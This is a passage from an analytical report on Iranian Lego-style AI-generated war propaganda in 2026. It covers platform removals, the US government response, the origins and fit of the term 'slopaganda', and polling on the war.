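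YouTube may have had more routine reasons. It doesn't let people whose channel it has terminated open another, so it could have removed a replacement channel regardless of its content. Many accounts were also uploading the same clips, which automated systems tend to treat as a sign of spam. "Deceptive practices" might also cover a group that hides a government customer. But YouTube probably hadn't concluded that Explosive Media was doing this, because it would have been a much better explanation to give the press, and YouTube didn't give it.

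The rule fits other war content on YouTube far better. On 23 March, four days before the first suspension, DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) described a network of more than two dozen channels that imitated news programmes. The channels used synthetic presenters, sometimes reported destruction that never happened, and together had close to two million subscribers.

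### Iran's protest

On 13 April Esmaeil Baqaei, the Iranian foreign ministry's spokesman, asked on X why a country that "proudly hosts Pixar" and Disney had shut down an animation channel. He answered, "Simply to suppress the truth about their 'illegal war' on Iran", according to The Express Tribune's *Iran criticises YouTube ban on LEGO-style war satire channel* (2026). He also called the channel independent, although the BBC had published Mr Explosive's admission the day before that the Iranian government was a customer.

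Baqaei accused YouTube of protecting the American administration's story about the war. Lawrence Cline, the retired intelligence officer who wrote *Legos at War*, thought it "might be fair to assume" that the US government had quietly encouraged the removal. Neither offered evidence. Cline found it curious that the videos stayed up on X. That is a good reason to doubt his guess, because officials who wanted the videos gone would be unlikely to overlook X.

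The Iranian government was in a poor position to complain about censorship. It had blocked X for years, and on the day Baqaei posted there, its latest internet blackout was in its 45th day and had cut off about 99% of the country. His complaint about YouTube was still reasonable, because the company had removed political satire during a war and given a reason that nobody outside it could check.

### Instagram, TikTok and Telegram

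Instagram blocked the group's account for several hours on Thursday 9 April, then restored it. "Look, we survived the ban," the group wrote. The following week, AFP cited US media reports that Instagram had taken the account down, and said another account under the group's name was active. This may have been the same block or a second one. Meta, which owns Instagram, didn't reply to AFP, so the reason for the block is unknown.

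The videos got the most views on TikTok, which made it more important to the group than YouTube. The group's TikTok account was still running in mid-April. RRM Canada says platforms "frequently" removed Lego-style videos for violating their terms of service, but doesn't break the removals down by platform or by rule. The BBC reported that platforms were closing accounts that distributed the videos, and that new accounts kept appearing.

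Telegram seems to have done nothing. If the group lost an account elsewhere, it could still use Telegram to tell its followers where to go next, ask them for money and keep every video available for others to copy.

### X and the video about Lindsey Graham

X took no action against the group for the first four months. In July it removed the video about Senator Graham's death, in which "Laura" is the next name on a checklist. "They removed this video after 1.9M views and locked our X account," the group wrote on Telegram, according to The Jerusalem Post. The newspaper confirmed that the video was no longer on X, but the view count and the account lock are the group's own claims.

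Laura Loomer had complained on X that the video was a death threat against her, and The Jerusalem Post's wording implies that her complaint led to the removal. X doesn't appear to have explained its decision. Its rules forbid threats of violence, which would be a much better reason for removing this video, whose checklist pointed to a living person, than for banning a cartoon about missiles.

X acted too late to keep the video from a large audience. Posts like this tend to get most of their views quickly. The Iranian embassy's clip of Jesus punching Trump, for instance, got about 70% of its early views on the first day. X's account locks are also usually temporary. The group was still active on 30 November, when China's CGTN promoted its interview with Mr Explosive, according to Gooya News.

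### Why the platforms' rules fit badly

Platforms have at least five kinds of rules that might apply to foreign propaganda, but none were written for openly partisan cartoons.

| Rule | Removals that rested on it | Fit with the Lego-style videos |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and threats | YouTube's ban, according to the group; probably X's removal of the Graham video | Poor for battles between toys, good for the checklist |
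| Spam and deception | YouTube's ban, according to YouTube | Unclear, because YouTube gave no details |
| Sanctions | None known | Would depend on proof of a tie to a sanctioned body |
| Coordinated accounts | None known against Explosive Media | Poor, because the group posts under its own name |
| AI labelling | None known | Poor, because viewers can see that the videos are artificial |

The rule on coordinated accounts does catch a good deal of Iranian propaganda. In August Meta removed four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts run from Iran, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). The accounts had posted memes against Republicans, some made with AI, and messages about immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Much of this material would have suited Explosive Media, but unlike Explosive Media, some of the accounts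 posed as ordinary Americans.

After an earlier removal of about 300 accounts and pages, David Agranovich, who leads Meta's work against such networks, told reporters how they operate. The operators first "build relationships" and only later introduce their political message, he said, according to The Record. Someone who has chatted with a supposed neighbour for months has no idea that Iran is involved, while a viewer of a Lego-style video with the logo "Explosive News Team" can at least look up who made it.

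Meta's rule is about whether accounts are honest about who is speaking, so it could remove a joke about Trump from a fake Texan and leave nearly the same joke on Explosive Media's account. But Explosive Media, though open about its name, hid that it had a government customer. Several platforms have put labels on state-owned outlets such as RT, and a studio that does some work for a government falls somewhere between RT and a private citizen. A label mentioning that customer would have suited the case better than a ban for spam.

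Sanctions would give a platform a simpler reason to stop serving Explosive Media. If someone proved that the Revolutionary Guards ran the group, an American company would risk breaking the law by providing it with services. Nobody has proved this, and there is no public sign that the US has put the group on a sanctions list. Even if either happened, American sanctions law has exemptions for films and other information, so a platform could argue that hosting the videos was legal.

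Platforms also enforce sanctions unevenly. TTP, a group that monitors technology companies, found that YouTube was still hosting videos by people whom the US had sanctioned for supporting the Guards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Youtube platforming members sanctioned by US for supporting IRGC, TTP says*. TTP warned advertisers that their ads could appear on those videos.

Under X's main rule on AI war footage, paid creators who post such videos without disclosing the AI lose their share of advertising revenue for 90 days, and repeat offenders lose it permanently, according to Particle.news' *AI War Fakes Flood Social Platforms During Iran Conflict*. That might deter someone who fakes a missile strike on Tel Aviv for the money, but it would do little to stop a group with other sources of income. Disclosure wouldn't help much either, because viewers can already see that a Lego-style Trump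 is artificial.

### Whether the ban backfired

Politico reported on 7 April that removing the original YouTube channel had "only amplified interest". One re-uploaded video reached 2 million views, and the group's newest video got 2,000 reposts on X within hours.

These numbers show that the ban failed to stop the videos, but they are weaker evidence that it helped them. The videos were becoming more popular anyway, and by the day after the first suspension, the Brazilian user's repost on X had done far better than the group's own posts. AFP later concluded, more cautiously, that the suspension had had "limited impact" on the group's reach because other creators were still sharing the videos on YouTube.

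Because of the ban, the group lost its subscribers on YouTube, the world's largest video site, and any place its old videos had in the site's recommendations. It also got a round of news coverage and a complaint from the foreign ministry on its behalf. Nobody has published the figures that would show whether the ban helped or hurt the group overall, such as daily views of the same videos across YouTube before and after 27 March.

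### The Lego Group's silence

The Lego Group, the Danish company whose toys the videos imitate, declined to comment to The National, which had asked from April onwards by email, through the company's website and on LinkedIn. The only answer came from a public relations firm: "There's no comment from the Lego Group." Combs (2026), in *Toy company treads gingerly on Lego-style pro-Iran videos*, compared this with the company's reaction in 2020, when a Chinese state-linked outlet used similar toy figures to mock the American response to Covid-19. A representative told Business Insider at the time that Lego had not been involved "in any way" and was focusing on bringing play to children.

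Max Lesser of the FDD called the silence a completely different approach from 2020. The difference is fairly small, though, since the 2020 statement didn't criticise the video or threaten to sue. Lesser guessed that the company wanted to avoid offending anyone over such a divisive war, and his colleague Max Meizlish guessed that it might be afraid of hackers linked to Iran.

The Lego Group could use the copyright and trademark complaint procedures at YouTube, TikTok and X without suing anyone in Tehran, even if, as some people online joked, Iran doesn't have to obey American copyright law. There is no public sign that it has done so. YouTube's spam rules mention unauthorised use of third-party content, but nothing connects the ban to a complaint from Lego.

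A complaint from Lego might not have succeeded, because video makers can defend some imitations as parody. It would also have produced headlines linking Lego with Iran, which the company could reasonably want to avoid. Warner Bros., which released the Lego films, didn't immediately respond to The National either.

### What the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon did

The White House answered Iran's viral AI videos with one line, saying the propaganda "clearly has no basis in reality", according to the Wall Street Journal article in To Vima. Lesser complained in May that the White House had largely avoided the subject.

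Defense Secretary Hegseth spoke about Iran's use of AI at a briefing on 19 March. Tuquero reported him as saying that Iran made up "fake reports and fake images to lie to their own people", though most Iranians were offline. He was referring to invented scenes from the war, which are a different problem from Iran's Lego-style videos.

The State Department came closest to having a policy. At the end of March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent a cable to American embassies and consulates about countering foreign propaganda. *Marco Rubio urges US diplomats to use X to fight 'anti-American propaganda'* (Satter, 2026) reports that he told diplomats to use X and to work with the military's psychological operations units. The department said it would use "every tool in our diplomatic toolkit" while protecting Americans' right to free expression.

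Rubio's aims in the cable included promoting trustworthy information and exposing fakes. According to a Lawfare newsletter, he suggested that embassies use AI tools and Community Notes, the corrections that X users write and rate. The newsletter's writer doubted that individual embassies, which probably had enough crises already, could counter well-funded campaigns that had been running for years. *The State Department's X Directive and the End of Platform Independence* (Klonick, 2026) says it would once have been "unthinkable" for such a cable to endorse a social media platform by name.

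Community Notes are weak against jokes, like any other fact-check. X was also the platform where Iran's embassies were doing best, so Rubio was sending his diplomats to compete with them there.

His diplomats soon reported that they were struggling. US embassies in Bahrain, Azerbaijan and Indonesia warned that pro-Iran messages were increasing hostility to the US, according to Aaj News' *Iran war damaging US reputation and partnerships globally*, which summarised cables obtained by Politico. The embassies could mostly share only messages that headquarters had already approved, and they asked for more freedom to respond. Iran's embassy in Zimbabwe joked that it had lost the keys to the strait, presumably without waiting for approval.

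The US government was more willing to act against conventional propaganda and media. The Revolutionary Guards published a 26-page open letter to American voters in late September. The State Department dismissed it a day later as a desperate smokescreen (Watkins, 2026, *IRGC letter to American voters is desperate smokescreen, US says*). NPR reported in April that the government had seized web domains during the war, but nothing public suggests that any belonged to Explosive Media.

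The State Department twice waived mandatory sanctions on Iran's state broadcaster in 2026, according to *US Mysteriously Waives Sanctions Against Iran's Bloodthirsty State Broadcaster, Again* (Kredo, 2026), an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon based on notices to Congress. Kredo says the waivers enabled the broadcaster to air forced confessions and encourage assassinations. That seems overstated, because the broadcaster doesn't need American permission to operate in Iran. But the waivers make it harder to argue that Washington was using every tool it had against Iranian propaganda.

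Congress was quieter still. The best-known reactions from its members were Democrats' complaints about the White House's own strike videos.

### Government advertising about the war

By autumn, the administration was paying to promote the war to Americans. In *Trump Splashes National Security Cash on Propaganda Ads*, Vaillancourt (2026) described a taxpayer-funded ad styled like a film trailer, released seven months into a war that Trump had first said would take a couple of weeks.

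The Democratic National Committee sued in October over government ads that praised the operations in Iran and Venezuela and attacked Trump's opponents as "Marxists". Less than a week before the midterm elections, federal judge Loren AliKhan froze the $20 million that the White House budget office had set aside for the ads. She found that the administration had probably broken the law by using public money to finance a national campaign, according to Common Dreams (2026).

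The ads show that the administration was willing to spend heavily on persuasion, at least when the audience was American, although the ads weren't a reply to Iran's videos.

### The offices that closed in 2025

Critics often blame the muted response on cuts the administration made a year before the war. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi dissolved the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which investigated foreign disinformation and election interference. She said this would free resources for other work. In April Rubio closed R/FIMI, the State Department office that tracked foreign information campaigns. The office was what remained of the Global Engagement Center, which the Obama administration created in 2016, according to Defense One (2025).

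Rubio gave free speech as his reason, saying the center had "actively silenced and censored the voices of Americans". Its officials denied this, and Defense One wrote that there was no evidence for it. The complaint had some basis, though. FOX 29's *State Department shuts down disinformation office targeting Russia, China, Iran* reports that the center occasionally named American websites and social media accounts that it believed were spreading foreign propaganda. People can reasonably object when a government office criticises the country's own citizens, even though criticising them isn't the same as silencing them.

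The cuts also hit American broadcasting abroad. Voice of America, which had reached an estimated 354 million people a week in nearly 50 languages, stopped broadcasting for the first time in its 83-year history. The administration also cut off the money for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, according to Adam Kinzinger's *America Went Silent — and Iran Won the Meme War*. Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman who opposes Trump, helped set up the Global Engagement Center, so he has some stake in its reputation. He acknowledges that Congress had already let the center's legal authority lapse in December 2024, before Trump returned to office.

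Some American broadcasting in Persian continued. Voice of America recalled Persian-language staff from leave when Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and RFE/RL was still covering the war in 2026. A stronger Persian service would have helped Iranians during a blackout, especially by shortwave radio or satellite television, but it wouldn't have countered the Lego-style videos, which were in English and aimed at people outside Iran.

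*Legos at War* says that the loss of the State Department office "almost certainly" made a unified response harder, which seems right. Specialists in the closed offices could have traced who ran the accounts, compared what different embassies were seeing and given diplomats material to use. After the closures, embassies had to do more of this themselves.

But an office that studies propaganda may not know how to respond to it. During Trump's first term, the Global Engagement Center funded the Iran Disinformation Project to expose false claims from Tehran. Tuquero recounts that the State Department shelved the project in 2019 after its Twitter account began trolling journalists, activists and academics. That precedent is a reason to doubt that the center would have beaten Iran at humorous propaganda in 2026.

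The government also hadn't lost the ability to respond quickly. The State Department answered the Guards' letter within a day, and the White House's social media team answered a pop singer's complaint with a taunt. The embassies said they had to wait for approved messages. That rule reflects how headquarters used its staff, and closing R/FIMI doesn't explain it. The cuts probably explain some of the weak response abroad and much less of the silence in Washington.

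### Free speech and the White House's own videos

The administration's objection to policing speech could explain why officials didn't publicly press platforms to remove the videos, since Rubio had closed an office over much milder behaviour. It would be a weaker explanation for not replying to them, because a reply doesn't censor anyone. Rubio's March cable shows that he had no objection to answering foreign propaganda, or even to involving the military. The administration was also willing to restrict some information, and pressed satellite companies to hold back pictures of the war zone.

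The White House couldn't easily call the Lego-style videos childish or tasteless while its own videos mixed footage of real strikes with SpongeBob and *Call of Duty*. Trump had also posted AI-generated pictures of himself for months, and the Iranian embassies adapted one of them. No official has given this as a reason for staying quiet, so it is an inference.

Officials may also have thought they were already responding. The White House had defended its strike videos to PBS, and Darren Linvill told RTÉ that its memes were reaching Trump's base. If the communications team judged itself by that audience, it had little reason to worry about what people in Indonesia were watching. This is probably the most important explanation, because it fits both the large output at home and the unanswered requests from embassies.

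### The case for saying little

There is also a reasonable argument that silence was the right choice. Brandt, the former intelligence official, points out that this kind of humour favours the underdog, and the United States can't convincingly claim to be one. An angry official statement would have made Washington look "intimidated by a bunch of plastic toys". Steven Cheung, the White House communications director, had made a similar point about complaints over his own videos.

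The YouTube ban gives this argument some support, because it didn't stop the videos and it let Iran's foreign ministry pose as a defender of free speech during an internet blackout. If the US government had openly asked for the ban, Baqaei's accusation would have been true.

American law also limits the government's power to keep foreign propaganda from people who want to see it. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. An official who demanded the removal of a cartoon about the president would probably be sued.

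The argument for restraint is weaker where a video makes a factual claim or a threat. The government could have corrected the story about the captured airman in a sentence, without mentioning the Lego-style video. Threats against Loomer and others were a matter for the police as well as for X. The government should also have answered the embassies' warnings, even if only to let the embassies write their own posts.

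Brandt's own proposals mostly don't target the jokes. She wants AI companies to publish more of what they know, because they can see propagandists drafting promotional material and even writing performance reviews of their own campaigns. To show what can be done about hidden networks, she cites the US military's reported disruption of a Russian troll farm around the 2018 midterms, which took it offline for a few days. She firmly opposes responding with secret American influence campaigns. "We're not good at them," she writes, and she expects others would eventually expose them. Rubio's instruction to work with psychological operations units doesn't necessarily mean secret campaigns, but those units sometimes hide the source of their messages, so her warning applies to part of the policy Washington adopted.

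## What "slopaganda" means and whether the word fits

During the war, people used "slopaganda" for Lego-style raps, embassy memes, fake strike footage and the White House's film montages. The researchers who gave the word its modern meaning were worried more narrowly about unwanted AI-generated content that came in huge quantities and that AI could tailor to each reader. The war's best-known videos only partly fit that description.

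### From film gossip to Word of the Year

The earliest known use of "slopaganda" is from 25 July 1925, when *The Pathfinder*, a weekly magazine in Washington, advertised "interesting slopaganda for those to whom life is just one movie after another". The article was Hollywood news and gossip, according to Merriam-Webster's *slopaganda* (2026), which interprets "slop" here as gushing sentiment. Oxford University Press explains the 1920s word as shorthand for something poorly made or thoughtless. Both meanings suit film gossip and have little to do with politics.

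The modern word comes from *Slopaganda*, a 2025 paper by Michał Klincewicz, a cognitive scientist at Tilburg University in the Netherlands; Mark Alfano, a philosopher at Macquarie University in Australia; and Amir Ebrahimi Fard, an independent researcher. They call the word "our neologism", so they had probably never heard of *The Pathfinder*.

The modern sense is a little older than the end of 2025, the date Oxford gives. The three had posted a preprint by March 2025, and on 24 April Macquarie published an explainer for general readers, Skelly (2025), *'Slopaganda' and its potential to upend elections on a knife edge*. The word was in public use at least ten months before the first strikes on Iran.

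The war seems to have brought the word into newspapers. Merriam-Webster published its entry on 11 June, and two of its three press examples are about the war. But the war may not explain most of the 1,300% rise that Oxford measured. News coverage of the US midterm elections drove the increase, especially coverage of satirical attack ads against Democrats, according to Inquisitr's *Oxford names 'slopaganda' its 2026 Word of the Year* (2026). Inquisitr was relaying a New York Times article that cited Oxford, so the account is third-hand. This explanation does fit the example that Grathwohl of Oxford Languages chose, a picture of Canada geese with human hands carrying machine guns.

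Oxford's experts chose "slopaganda" after looking at usage data, a public vote and public commentary. The other words on the shortlist were "doomerism", "microdrama" and "post-literate". The choice is good evidence that people were talking about AI propaganda in 2026, but not that the propaganda worked.

### The 2025 paper's argument

The paper combines definitions of propaganda and slop. It defines propaganda as the intentional manipulation of beliefs to achieve political ends. It traces "slop" to a May 2024 blog post by the programmer Simon Willison, who used the word for unwanted AI-generated content, much as "spam" means unwanted email. Slopaganda is then unwanted AI-generated content that someone spreads to manipulate beliefs for political ends.

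Klincewicz and colleagues point out that propagandists can use true information as well as false to steer people's attention. Their example is a news site that reports crimes by white people as "crime" and crimes by Black people as "Black crime".

They claim that slopaganda differs from older propaganda in four ways:

- Targeting: a newspaper looks the same to every reader, but AI can write a separate version for each group or even each person, based on things like location, personality and the hours they spend online.
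- Scale: AI produces large volumes of content quickly and cheaply. The authors cite a report that News Corp Australia was publishing 3,000 AI-generated "local" stories a week.
- Scope: the content is varied enough to suit many audiences and situations.
- Speed: social networks and recommendation systems spread it faster than older media could.

The rest of the argument is about psychology. People have far more information available than they have time to read, so they turn to whatever catches and holds their attention. Threats, conspiracy theories and alarming stories do this especially well, and an AI model can produce as many of them as anyone asks for.

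Repetition then makes claims feel true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In the classic 1977 experiment, Lynn Hasher and colleagues asked students to rate how likely plausible statements were to be true, in three sessions two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session, and the students' confidence in those rose each time, whether or not they were true. The usual explanation is that people take familiarity as a sign of truth. Later researchers found the effect with many kinds of statements and many intervals between repetitions.

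The last step in the argument is that refuting a claim takes more work than inventing it. The paper cites "Brandolini's law", which began as a Twitter joke by the programmer Alberto Brandolini and holds that refuting bullshit takes ten times as much energy as producing it. Nobody measured the tenfold figure, and it looks too low for some examples from the war. The maker of the fake bombing of Tel Aviv only had to type a short description, while the fact-checker Malashenko had to gather several kinds of evidence to debunk it.

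The theory is that a propagandist with AI can repeat an attention-grabbing claim so often, and in so many versions, that it becomes familiar before anyone has finished refuting it. Each step has some support, but the idea that together they make propaganda unusually effective is a hypothesis, and the authors say it needs more research.

### Flooding the zone

Alfano and Klincewicz applied the word to the war in April 2026, in an article for The Conversation that the Indian fact-checking site BOOM republished as *Lego To Deepfakes* (2026). The original headline said that the US and Iran were "flooding the zone" with AI-generated noise. "Flooding the zone" comes from Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, who recommended it in much cruder terms as a way to deal with the media.

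As AI content spreads, Alfano and Klincewicz expect people to get better at spotting it but also to start mistaking real material for it. Trust would then fall even in sources that deserve it. Once people can't tell which sources are reliable, they can choose to believe whatever they find "comforting, invigorating or infuriating".

In slides from May 2026, the paper's three authors add that mistaking real content for slop may damage trust as much as falling for a fake. Something like this happened after the Minab strike, when AI models wrongly matched a real photograph of the children's graves to other disasters.

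Conditions in the early weeks of the war were close to ideal for this because most Iranians were offline and satellite pictures were scarce. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* describes how false content filled the gap between the demand for credible information and the supply.

The claim that doubt leads people to believe whatever they like is weaker. People who no longer know what to trust might equally believe nothing, or go back to the newspaper they have always read. None of the main studies of the war's propaganda measured whether trust fell.

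Two American examples in the slides also suggest a different problem, that people can hold on to a feeling after the evidence for it fails, even without a flood of AI content. Amy Kremer, a Republican official from Georgia, shared an AI-generated picture of a crying girl after a hurricane in 2024. She then wrote that she didn't know where it had come from and that "honestly, it doesn't matter", because it was "emblematic" of real suffering. She wasn't interested in looking for a reliable source. The broadcaster Chris Cuomo fell for a deepfake of the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. He could identify the reliable source and admitted his mistake, but he went on demanding that she answer his "central claim".

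Flooding the zone and making propaganda are also different aims, and they can conflict. Thousands of contradictory clips help someone who wants to confuse the public, but they get in the way of someone who wants Americans to notice one story and remember that Trump bombed a school. The fake strike footage mostly caused confusion, whatever its makers intended. Explosive Media was clearly trying to make people remember a particular story.

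### How the theory fits the Lego-style videos

The videos were quick and cheap to make, which fits the theory. If a conventional studio of the same size needed a month for a film that Explosive Media could make in a day, AI made the work about thirty times faster. That is a large gain, though smaller than the "orders of magnitude" the paper claims for slopaganda in general.

Explosive Media's total output was small, though. Even if it released a video every day, News Corp's 3,000 stories a week would be more than 400 times as many items. Its videos seemed to be everywhere because thousands of people copied them. The repetitive clips of crying soldiers and coffins that Cyabra found are much better examples of AI slop.

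"Unwanted" is hard to apply here. If it means that viewers didn't ask for the content, it covers nearly everything in a TikTok or X feed, including films by professional animators. If it means that viewers disliked the content, it doesn't hold for many of the people who saw these videos. Americans lip-synced to the songs, and protesters reportedly used the pictures at rallies. The group also put its music on Spotify, where listeners generally choose what they play. No doubt many other people saw a Lego-style video in their feed and wished they hadn't, but nobody knows how many.

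Alfano and Klincewicz may have noticed the difficulty. Their April article describes slopaganda as AI slop that serves propagandistic purposes, without calling it unwanted. The word "unwanted" reappeared in the slides a month later, under the heading "a tentative definition".

Targeting is the part of the definition that fits the videos worst. Everyone who watched "L.O.S.E.R." saw the same video. NUS Middle East Institute describes the clips as aimed at Western audiences in general, and 404 Media thought Iran was addressing the broad American public. The writers included material for different groups, such as George Floyd for people angry at the police and "Make Israel Great Again" for disappointed Trump voters. But that is a common way to attract a large audience, and it is not the same as sending each person a different version.

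The platforms' recommendation systems did some targeting by choosing which users saw each post, but they would have done the same for a hand-drawn video. The definition in the May slides suits the war better. It distinguishes slopaganda only by scale, speed and scope, and "scope" there means the size of the audience rather than how well the content suits different people.

The paper also uses an idea from the philosopher Adam Morton to describe whom slopaganda serves inside a violent movement. It gives foot soldiers a reason to act and bureaucrats a justification for authorising the action, while the ideologues at the top direct the effort. This could describe what Iranian state television does at home. It doesn't cover a song in English telling the enemy's citizens that their leaders have betrayed them, because the song is meant to stop people from acting.

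### Whether repetition could make a cartoon believable

The illusory truth effect doesn't work on every claim. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, whose 2018 study the paper cites, found that people rated fake news headlines as more accurate if they had seen them once before. But repetition didn't make absurd statements, such as that the earth is a perfect square, seem more accurate. So repeatedly seeing a Lego-style Trump beside Satan shouldn't make viewers believe the scene really happened.

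Alfano and Klincewicz accept this. "No one is misled", they write of Trump's fighter-jet video, and they hope the same is true of the Lego figures. They think such videos express feelings and create associations, such as between Trump and Satan or between the United States and evil. Grathwohl says much the same about absurd images. According to Oxford's announcement, AI content can influence how people understand the world whether it looks plausible or obviously fake.

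That is a reasonable account of what the videos were for, but it needs a different mechanism from the one in the paper, because an association isn't a statement that can feel true or false. What psychologists call evaluative conditioning fits better: people can come to dislike something because they keep seeing it next to unpleasant things. This should be harder to do with Donald Trump than with an unfamiliar person, because almost every American already has a firm opinion of him.

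Repetition could still matter for the claims behind the pictures. The idea that Trump attacked Iran to distract people from the Epstein files is unproven, but it isn't absurd like the claim that the earth is square. It came up in video after video, and Iran's embassies, American activists and anonymous accounts all repeated it. If the illusory truth effect played a part in this war, it most likely did so by making this claim more believable.

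The claim that "no one is misled" also goes slightly too far, because viewers can see that a figure is made of plastic and still believe the story it acts out, as the TikTok influencer did with the videos about the American pilot. Alfano and Klincewicz do acknowledge that people can take jokes seriously once the jokes leave their original setting, which scholars call "context collapse". The influencer's mistake was simpler, because she believed the story even though she understood what kind of video it was.

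### The White House video as a comparison

The April article's opening example of the "brave new world of slopaganda" is the White House's video of real strikes and film clips. If Axios was right that the White House made its montages without AI, the video doesn't meet the authors' definition. Neither does the old war footage they mention next.

Trump's personal posts raise a different problem, because the 2025 paper says that one-off AI posts by people who already have large audiences don't count as slopaganda. But the April article includes his fighter-jet video and another that shows his future presidential library as a skyscraper with a golden elevator. The authors had evidently widened the term within a year, and most journalists used it even more loosely.

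The White House video is more useful as a comparison, because it shows what propaganda could achieve in this war without AI. It drew tens of millions of views. It was emotional and hard to ignore, and it linked American bombing with famous heroes much as the Lego-style videos linked Trump with the devil. The Iranian embassies' joke about losing the keys to the strait also spread, though it was plain text.

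Several of the features in the theory of slopaganda don't depend on generative AI. How fast a video spreads and how many people see it depend mainly on the platforms. AI clearly changed who could make an animated film and how soon after the news they could make it. The White House has a paid media team and a century of Hollywood films to take clips from. Before these tools existed, ten people in Iran couldn't have answered the White House with original animation and songs, or at least not in the same week.

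### Emma Briant's objection

The propaganda scholar Emma Briant thinks the word is "too weak" for content she considers powerful and "highly sophisticated", according to the BBC article republished by MyJoyOnline. Other coverage supports her point about quality. 404 Media called the cartoons "lavishly animated", and the programme note for a KQED interview with Klincewicz describes the videos as "surprisingly high quality", though it also uses the word "slopaganda".

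Oxford's definition includes the term "low-quality", which is a serious problem when applying the word to Explosive Media. If the definition is taken literally, the better the group's videos get, the less they count as slopaganda. The 2025 definition describes the content as unwanted but doesn't mention quality. The Associated Press report *'Slopaganda' is Oxford's word of the year, reflecting concerns about AI content* (ABC News, 2026) gives both definitions without noting the difference.

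The confusion probably comes from "slop", which can mean that something is cheap or careless, or that there is too much of it. The Lego-style videos were cheap but not careless, since somebody had to follow American politics closely and write rhymes about it.

Briant's word "powerful" is more doubtful, because a well-made video may not change its viewers' opinions, and view counts don't measure whether it did. "Slopaganda" may make the videos sound weaker than they are, but a term chosen to sound menacing could just as easily overstate their power.

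The word is also risky because it is always an insult. Merriam-Webster notes that people use it "disapprovingly", which makes it easy to dismiss the other side's videos without addressing their claims. For example, someone could dismiss the film about the Minab school strike as slop, even though the strike was real.

Tine Munk, who studies cyber warfare at Nottingham Trent University, offered the BBC another term, "defensive memetic warfare". It usefully covers memes made with or without AI. But "defensive" describes how the makers see themselves and is a strange word for a video that ends with a checklist of people who might die next. Munk was more persuasive about the risks. She said memes bypass the press and traditional diplomacy, which makes it easier for governments to misread each other and escalate. Trump's video of Kharg Island in flames, four months later, is a good example.

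### The proposed remedies

The 2025 paper and the April article propose remedies at three levels. Individuals can learn to spot signs of AI, check where content comes from and block accounts that regularly spread slopaganda, which takes less effort than judging every post separately. Companies and regulators can watermark AI content and remove some of it. Governments can tax the large technology companies and spend the money on regulation and teaching digital literacy. The paper even proposes a wealth tax. The May slides support the government measures with Adam Smith's complaint about merchant companies that also governed countries, whose interests as merchants conflicted with their interests as rulers.

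The measures against fakes are sensible. Google's hidden watermark helped expose the fake satellite image of an American radar. Blocking would have worked well against the 41 accounts in the two networks that ISD found on X.

They would do much less about the Lego-style videos, which are openly artificial and which other people kept copying after YouTube banned the group. Only the advice to check the source helps. A viewer who looked up the group after mid-April could learn that the Iranian government was a customer, which might affect whether they shared the video.

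A tax wouldn't stop any particular video either, but it could pay for more fact-checkers. That would at least address the problem behind Brandolini's law, which is that the people refuting fakes are short of time and money.

### Which definition to use

Which of the war's videos count as slopaganda depends on the definition. The last column covers AI-generated footage that someone posted for a political purpose. When people post the same footage only for X's payments, it is slop, but by most definitions it isn't propaganda, because they don't care what anyone believes about Iran.

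| Definition | What it requires | Lego-style videos | White House video of 5 March | Fake AI strike footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klincewicz and colleagues, 2025 | AI-generated, unwanted, meant to manipulate beliefs for political ends | Doubtful | No | Yes |
| Merriam-Webster, June 2026 | Propaganda made partly or entirely with AI | Yes | No, if it used no AI | Yes |
| Oxford University Press, December 2026 | Low-quality propaganda made with generative AI and widely distributed online | Doubtful | No | Yes, if it is crude and spreads widely |

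Merriam-Webster's version works best for this war because it covers the Lego-style videos whether or not they are good and whether or not viewers wanted them. But it is very broad, and would include a speech that a politician's staff had polished with a chatbot. Adding Oxford's condition that the material spreads widely online removes most such cases.

A fairly modest version of the original concept remains. Generative AI lets a small group make political films quickly and cheaply, in a style that used to require a studio, and the results can appeal to people's feelings without fooling them about what they are looking at. The argument about how much effort refutation takes also holds, but mainly for fakes. The famous videos of 2026 aren't examples of personalised propaganda, which may yet become important and would be harder for outsiders to notice than a viral cartoon.

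## Whether the videos changed anyone's mind

By April 2026 many journalists thought Iran was winning the propaganda war. The Wall Street Journal article in To Vima said that Iran was "gaining ground in the information war". Al Jazeera's *'Vengeance for all'* credited the Lego-style videos with winning a "narrative war" against Trump, and 404 Media said Iran was "doing it better" than the United States. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Why Iranian Propaganda Is Getting Uncomfortably Good* asked how Iran had "come to dominate the information space".

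The videos were certainly popular, and the war was certainly not. But nobody has shown that the videos helped to make the war unpopular.

### Four meanings of "winning"

The claim that Iran was winning could mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence:

- More attention: view counts and reposts are enough, if the counts are comparable.
- More approval of Iran: pollsters would have to ask the same question about Iran before and after, and compare people who saw the videos with similar people who didn't.
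- Less support for the war: this needs the same kind of comparison, with a question about the war.
- Pressure on US policy: someone would have to show that officials changed a decision because of people the videos had influenced.

It is doubtful that Iran's videos even drew more attention than the White House's. Two White House videos drew more views than RRM Canada counted for all of Explosive Media's Lego-style videos in March, but that count left out X, so it doesn't prove the White House was ahead. Iran's videos did get a warmer reception. RTÉ claimed only that the tactic appears to work "at least in the narrow sense that the content travels".

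People can enjoy a cartoon about Trump without liking Iran's government any better. No published series of polls seems to track how Americans' opinion of Iran changed during the war. Gallup has usually asked about Iran each February, and for decades only a small minority has viewed the country favourably. Its next survey may offer the first useful comparison.

### What Americans thought of the war

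Most Americans opposed the war before Explosive Media released its first Lego-style video in English on 7 March. A day earlier, PBS News' *Majority of Americans oppose military action in Iran, new poll finds* (2026) reported that 56% opposed US military action and 44% supported it. Support had stayed fairly steady since January, before the strikes began.

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,524 adults from 16 to 22 March and found that 59% thought the US had made the wrong decision in using military force. In a Quinnipiac poll of registered voters from the same week, reported by Good Morning America, 54% were opposed. *Most Americans say there was not sufficient reason to start war* (Guskin, 2026) reports that four more polls, taken after the April ceasefire, found that most Americans saw no sufficient reason to start the war.

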